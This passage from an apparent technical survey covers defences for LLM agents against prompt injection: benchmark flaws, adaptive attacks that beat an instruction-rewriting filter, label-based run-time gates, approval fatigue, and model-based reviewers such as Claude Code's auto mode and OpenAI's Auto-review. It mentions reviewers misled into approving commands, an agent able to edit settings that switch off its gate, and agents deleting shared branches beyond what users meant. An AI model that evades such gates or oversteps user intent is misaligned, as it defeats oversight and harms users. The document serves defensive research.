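An attacker can keep changing an attack until it works, so how often a defense fails against a fixed set of attacks puts no upper limit on an attacker's success. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter in which a language model rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions. None of AgentDojo's standard attacks got past it. They then tried more deceptive attacks and had another model revise the failed ones up to ten times, using feedback from the filter. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 30% of these attacks succeeded. *AutoDojo* (2026) similarly reports that generated attacks worked where the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack had fallen to zero.

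Rewording an attack doesn't help against a rule that checks only labels, as long as the labels are right. An attacker would look instead for data with a wrong label or a tool with an undeclared effect.

### What AgentDojo measures

*SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of a user task and a planted instruction in AgentDojo. Of these, 560 involve office tasks, 144 banking, 140 travel and 105 Slack, so an average over all pairs mostly reflects office work. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that code written for each task examines the tool calls and the state of the simulated environment to determine whether an attack succeeded.

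According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), the strict version of AgentDojo's check counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments. A flow policy is meant to guarantee something else, such as that private data never reaches anyone without the right to read it. If an attacker tells the agent to email a private file and the agent sends it to a mistyped address, the agent has broken the policy, but AgentDojo doesn't count a successful attack. AgentDojo also has no general check for private data that an agent leaks by mistake when there is no attack.

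The reverse can happen too, as when AgentDojo counted a quoted hotel review as a successful attack on TACIT. Odersky and colleagues built their own test to measure whether secrets reached the agent's output, not whether an attacker had diverted the agent.

Attacks can also fail for reasons other than the gate. In the *Render Before Reading* trials, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the model often postponed payments whose details were incomplete. *APPA* leaves AgentDojo out of its tests partly because leading models already resist the benchmark's attacks without a gate.

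The completion figures also have problems. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found tasks in which the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could have succeeded. Correcting these tasks and some overly rigid scoring rules raised the share of tasks that an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed under attack from 61% to 72%. In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the test software gave the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent hadn't selected them. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

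### Checking the state or asking a model

A test can decide whether a run was safe by checking the final state or by asking a language model to judge the transcript. Checking the final state usually gives better evidence. For example, code can check whether a private file is attached to a public comment, and repeating the check on the same data gives the same answer. A language model's judgment can change with the model or the wording of the question, and hostile text in the transcript can influence it.

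*Bounded Loops* proves that if a run passes only when both the state check and the model approve it, adding the model can't let through any failure that the state check would have caught, though it may reject more good runs. If approval from either is enough, a deceived model can override the state check.

State checks have to be well designed. One of AgentDojo's Slack tasks requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent fails if it sends the right message and then an extra one. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on rigid yes-or-no checks of this kind.

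The final state also omits anything that leaves no trace, such as a secret sent out in a search query. To test a flow policy, the company can put a unique invented phrase in each private file and search every outgoing request for those phrases. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrased or encoded ones, though a model may be able to recognise them.

Some questions need judgement, such as whether a user asked for a deletion. Anthropic had a model grade real Claude Code sessions for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, Anthropic's safety system had already flagged all these sessions for review, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. The manual and auto mode sessions may also have involved different kinds of work.

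## Deciding at run time: allow, ask or deny

When an agent requests a tool call, the company may already have an effect set for the tool, labels on the data the model has read and a table of risk classes. The gate uses these to decide whether to allow the call, ask a person, or deny the call and send the agent the reason.

### The gate in seven steps

Suppose the triage agent requests `run_command("rm -r build")`.

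1. *Take the effect set.* The gate looks up the tool's stored effects and confirms that the company analysed the installed version. For `run_command`, the stored set contains all five effects.
2. *Resolve the arguments.* The gate works out which folder `build` refers to, following any links, and narrows the effect set to deleting that folder. For a message, it would work out who the recipients are.
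3. *Read the labels.* It takes the context label and the label of each argument.
4. *Apply the policy.* It computes the risk class and checks the rules on trusted action, permitted flow and the order of calls. If the results differ, the strictest one applies.
5. *Decide.* If a person has to answer, the gate shows them the resolved call. An error or a timeout counts as a refusal.
6. *Run the call with no more authority than the decision covered.* The gate runs the resolved command in a sandbox that can delete `build` but nothing else and has no network access.
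7. *Label the result.* The gate adds the result's label to the context label before the model reads the result.

A proof made in advance can remove some of these checks, but each proof leaves others in place:

| What an analysis has proved | What the gate can skip | What it still has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the tool never sends data out | comparing the data's permitted readers with the recipients | that the installed version is the one analysed |
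| the workflow always asks before it writes | the residual monitor for that rule | that the person agreed, and agreed to this patch |
| the program can't pass a private value to an outgoing call | tracking that value inside the program | the paths, hosts and commands that the program requests |

In an ordinary agent loop, the gate has to check the context label before every consequential call, because nobody can prove in advance which call the model will choose next.

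### Decisions for the triage agent

Call a session *clean* if the model has read only the engineer's request, and *tainted* if it has also read a stranger's issue and a private file. The company could then use this policy:

| Call | Clean session | Tainted session | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_issue(42)` | allow | allow | it changes nothing, though the result makes the session untrusted |
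| `read_file("notes.md")` | allow | allow | it sends nothing out, though only engineers may read what the agent writes next |
| `run_command("mkdir reports")` | allow | ask | a stranger's text may have prompted the change |
| `run_command("rm -r build")` | ask | ask | the company rates deletion as high risk |
| `run_command` with unknown effects | ask | deny | the command could do anything |
| `post_comment(42, ...)` | allow | ask | the comment may contain private data |

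Asking helps only if the reviewer can judge the call from what the approval prompt shows. A comment is usually short enough to read in full. A command that the gate can't interpret gives the reviewer little information, so in a tainted session the gate denies it, and the agent can try a simpler one. If no reviewer is available, the gate has to treat "ask" as "deny", or the agent can save the call for later.

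### Microsoft's prototypes

Microsoft has built working versions of several parts of this gate. In the design it describes, labels travel in the `_meta` field of MCP requests and results. A request can carry one label for the whole call and a different one for a single argument. A server can use the same field to publish a policy for each tool, written in Rego, a language for access rules.

Microsoft's example is an agent that wants to post a product announcement in a Teams channel, where only certain people may read the text. The policy works as follows:

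1. If the agent chose the call in a trusted context, allow it.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of channel members. If all of them may read the text, allow the call.
3. If some of them may not, ask the user and list the people who would gain access.

The gate can look this up without leaking the message, because the lookup request contains only the team and channel identifiers. Microsoft also restricts such lookups to read-only tools in a closed environment. A gate like this must treat a failed lookup as a denial. If it treated the failure as an empty member list, the call would pass, since an empty list contains nobody who lacks permission. The check covers only current members, but people who join later may be able to read older messages.

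The prototypes cover only some tools:

| Part | What it does | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's MCP server | labels the results of its tools when the client requests it | doesn't enforce any policy |
| open-source gateway | adds labels and policies to servers that lack them | someone has to write a result schema and a labelling function for each tool, and write or choose a policy |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, with the `FIDES_IFC` flag | keeps a context label and checks it before calls | covers selected tools from GitHub's server and no other MCP servers |
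| Microsoft Agent Framework | tracks labels, hides untrusted text and enforces policies | experimental, and available only in Python |

According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, GitHub's labelling code leaves enforcement to a separate service, so turning on the labels blocks nothing by itself. For tools without a policy, Microsoft suggests using MCP's hints. For example, a gate could require all arguments to be public before allowing a read-only tool that contacts outsiders. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the server's hints being true.

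Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the Agent Framework module in May, and the current documentation still marks it as experimental. Its example is also a triage agent, with a `write_file` tool instead of `run_command`. `write_file` isn't permitted to run in an untrusted context, and `post_comment` isn't permitted to run in a private one. The developer can have the module block calls that break these rules or ask a person. A dry-run mode tracks labels without blocking anything, so a company can estimate how often the gate would intervene before switching it on.

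At release, the module treated results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the default is now untrusted and public, which is safer against injection but no safer against leaks. If a developer forgets to label `read_file`, its results count as public, and the confidentiality limit on `post_comment` won't stop the agent from publishing them. A company with private data should change the default to private.

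Microsoft lists other limitations, including label creep. Approval prompts currently show the tool and the label that caused the block, with little further explanation.

### The cost of asking

Every approval prompt takes time, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% rejected the dangerous command.

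Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but users may still look more closely at one question about a whole plan or document than at twenty questions about single commands.

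### Planning to avoid interruptions

An agent can avoid some approval prompts by getting the same result in a different way. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, can do this because its planning model receives the policies and the context label. When the model justifies opening a variable, it must also list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

The list helps the model decide whether to ask the user to endorse the text. If no consequential call will follow, the model can open the text without asking, because the tainted context won't block anything it plans to do.

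To measure the benefit, Kolluri and colleagues count the calls in each run that break the policy and therefore need a person. They define two measures:

HITL load = total approvals needed across all completed tasks

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each ÷ all tasks

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any help. The results for o3-mini on AgentDojo were:

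| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

Label checks alone removed a third of the approvals, because nobody had to review calls that the labels showed to be safe. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES but completed more tasks without any. The difference in approvals was larger with o4-mini, where PRUDENTIA needed about 0.27 per completed task and FIDES needed 0.50.

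On the website benchmark WASP, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, while an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential click or keystroke needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and website. Hiding the injected text also helped PRUDENTIA complete more tasks. With o3-mini, it completed 58.3% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary agent.

These measures assume that the person approves every legitimate call and stops every malicious one. Anthropic's experiment suggests that real reviewers do much worse, which makes reducing the number of prompts more valuable but also means that the remaining prompts protect less than the benchmark assumes. Kolluri and colleagues add that label checks can replace approval only as a defence against attacks, since the checks don't catch a model that misunderstands the user or invents a fact.

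### Earning the right to run unattended

A gate can also ask for approval less often as an agent builds up a record of approved calls. Taneja and Weber keep a separate counter for each pair of a resource and a consequence class, such as writing documentation in one repository. Each approval adds one to the counter, and each rejection resets it to zero. When the counter reaches a threshold *N*, calls of that kind run without approval. An agent can therefore edit documentation in a repository without approval while still needing approval to change its business logic.

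Because of the resets, reaching the threshold usually takes more than *N* reviews. If each call is acceptable with probability *p*, and the reviewer always judges correctly, the expected number of reviews is

(1 − *p*^*N*) / ((1 − *p*) *p*^*N*)

The formula gives these results for the threshold of ten in Taneja and Weber's product and for the 59 that they propose for ordinary shell commands:

| True failure rate | Expected reviews with a threshold of 10 | Expected reviews with a threshold of 59 |
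| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11 | 81 |
| 5% | 13 | 392 |
| 10% | 19 | about 5,000 |

A threshold of 59 good calls in a row distinguishes a good agent from a bad one, which a threshold of ten hardly does, but reaching it can take many reviews. In Taneja and Weber's tests, an agent would have to install about 143 skills to accumulate 392 reviews of shell commands. The higher threshold also gives less assurance than it seems to, because the counter can restart any number of times, so even an agent that fails too often will eventually reach 59. A company could prevent this by limiting the number of resets.

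For the 13 most severe classes, which include deploying software and changing access rights, no clean record is long enough to justify letting an agent act unattended. Such a record puts a likely upper limit on how often the agent fails, but not on how much damage a failure does. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended calls would include five failures on average. That may be acceptable for documentation that someone can restore, but not for production databases.

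An earned permission should also apply only in clean sessions. A record the agent built while following engineers' requests is not evidence about commands influenced by a stranger's text. The gate should therefore keep checking labels after it stops asking for routine approval.

### Letting a model approve the call

Another way to reduce prompts is to have a separate language model review calls, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for Codex.

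The two systems check different calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow reads and edits inside the project, and the model checks most other actions, including shell commands. OpenAI's reviewer checks only calls that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly those that have to leave the sandbox, according to the *Auto-review* documentation.

They also give the reviewing model different information:

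| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the reviewer reads | the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | also the agent's visible replies and relevant tool outputs |
| Harmless calls stopped | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks or leaks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
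| Response to repeated denials | returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The Auto-review figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The error rates don't show which product is better, because the companies used different test cases. The 0.7% figure leaves out injections that tried to delete or alter data. With those included, Auto-review missed 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the missed cases too minor to block.

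Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it that a bad call is safe. It also withholds tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't always trace a value to its source. For instance, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer has more of this context and can look up missing facts, but hostile text in a tool output can reach it.

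Auto-review interrupts users much less often than manual approval. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The auto-reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

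In Anthropic's experiment with human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but it missed most of the dangerous actions in the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues chose. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode also stopped 19.8% of the harmless ones.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

An attacker can't use persuasive text to change the decision of a gate with fixed rules, because the gate doesn't interpret that text. The same labels and arguments always produce the same decision, so an auditor can reproduce it. Such a gate is also fast. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a rule-based gate that added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

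But such a gate can use only the facts its rules cover. In its test, AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks, which came from known techniques, but also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing "or", which resembled a common attack. Similarly, if someone marks a private file as public, a label check will let the agent publish it every time.

Fixed rules also can't determine what a user meant. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. No stranger had influenced the call and no private data was leaving, so a check for trusted action and permitted flow would have allowed it. A model that reads the request can infer that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

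The same flexibility leads to mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the branch's history. OpenAI's red teams also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

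A company can combine fixed rules with a model by applying the rules first and giving the model only the calls that would otherwise go to a person. The model should not be able to overturn a denial. A person should still decide on calls that are hard to reverse, and Anthropic itself recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Then a deceived model can approve only the calls the company has delegated to it.

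### Why the sandbox stays

Every gate will sometimes allow a call it should have stopped, and a sandbox limits the damage. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate layers in Codex. The operating system enforces limits on file and network access, and the approval policy determines when the agent has to ask. By default, the agent has no network access. For its own internal use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox, allows access to a list of expected hosts and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones.

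The sandbox must also protect the gate. Taneja and Weber's gate runs as a program on the agent's machine, and they acknowledge that an agent with a shell could edit the settings that start it. Their signed log would show changes to past records, but it wouldn't stop the agent from switching off the gate. Similarly, AEGIS doesn't check calls made outside the software it monitors. The company should keep the gate's files where the agent can't write to them and block any network route that bypasses the gate.

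Users can weaken a sandbox too, often to avoid interruptions. In September 2026, GitHub (2026) began previewing central control of Copilot's sandbox in JetBrains editors. Administrators can set limits on file and network access that override users' own settings.

The gate can also set the sandbox's limits for each call from the effect set it approved. For example, it might approve `make docs` as `write-local` without detecting that someone has added an upload to the Makefile. If the sandbox blocks network access because `send-out` isn't in the effect set, the upload fails. The company can also see from the failed connection that the effect set was wrong. This doesn't work if the command needs the network for another purpose.
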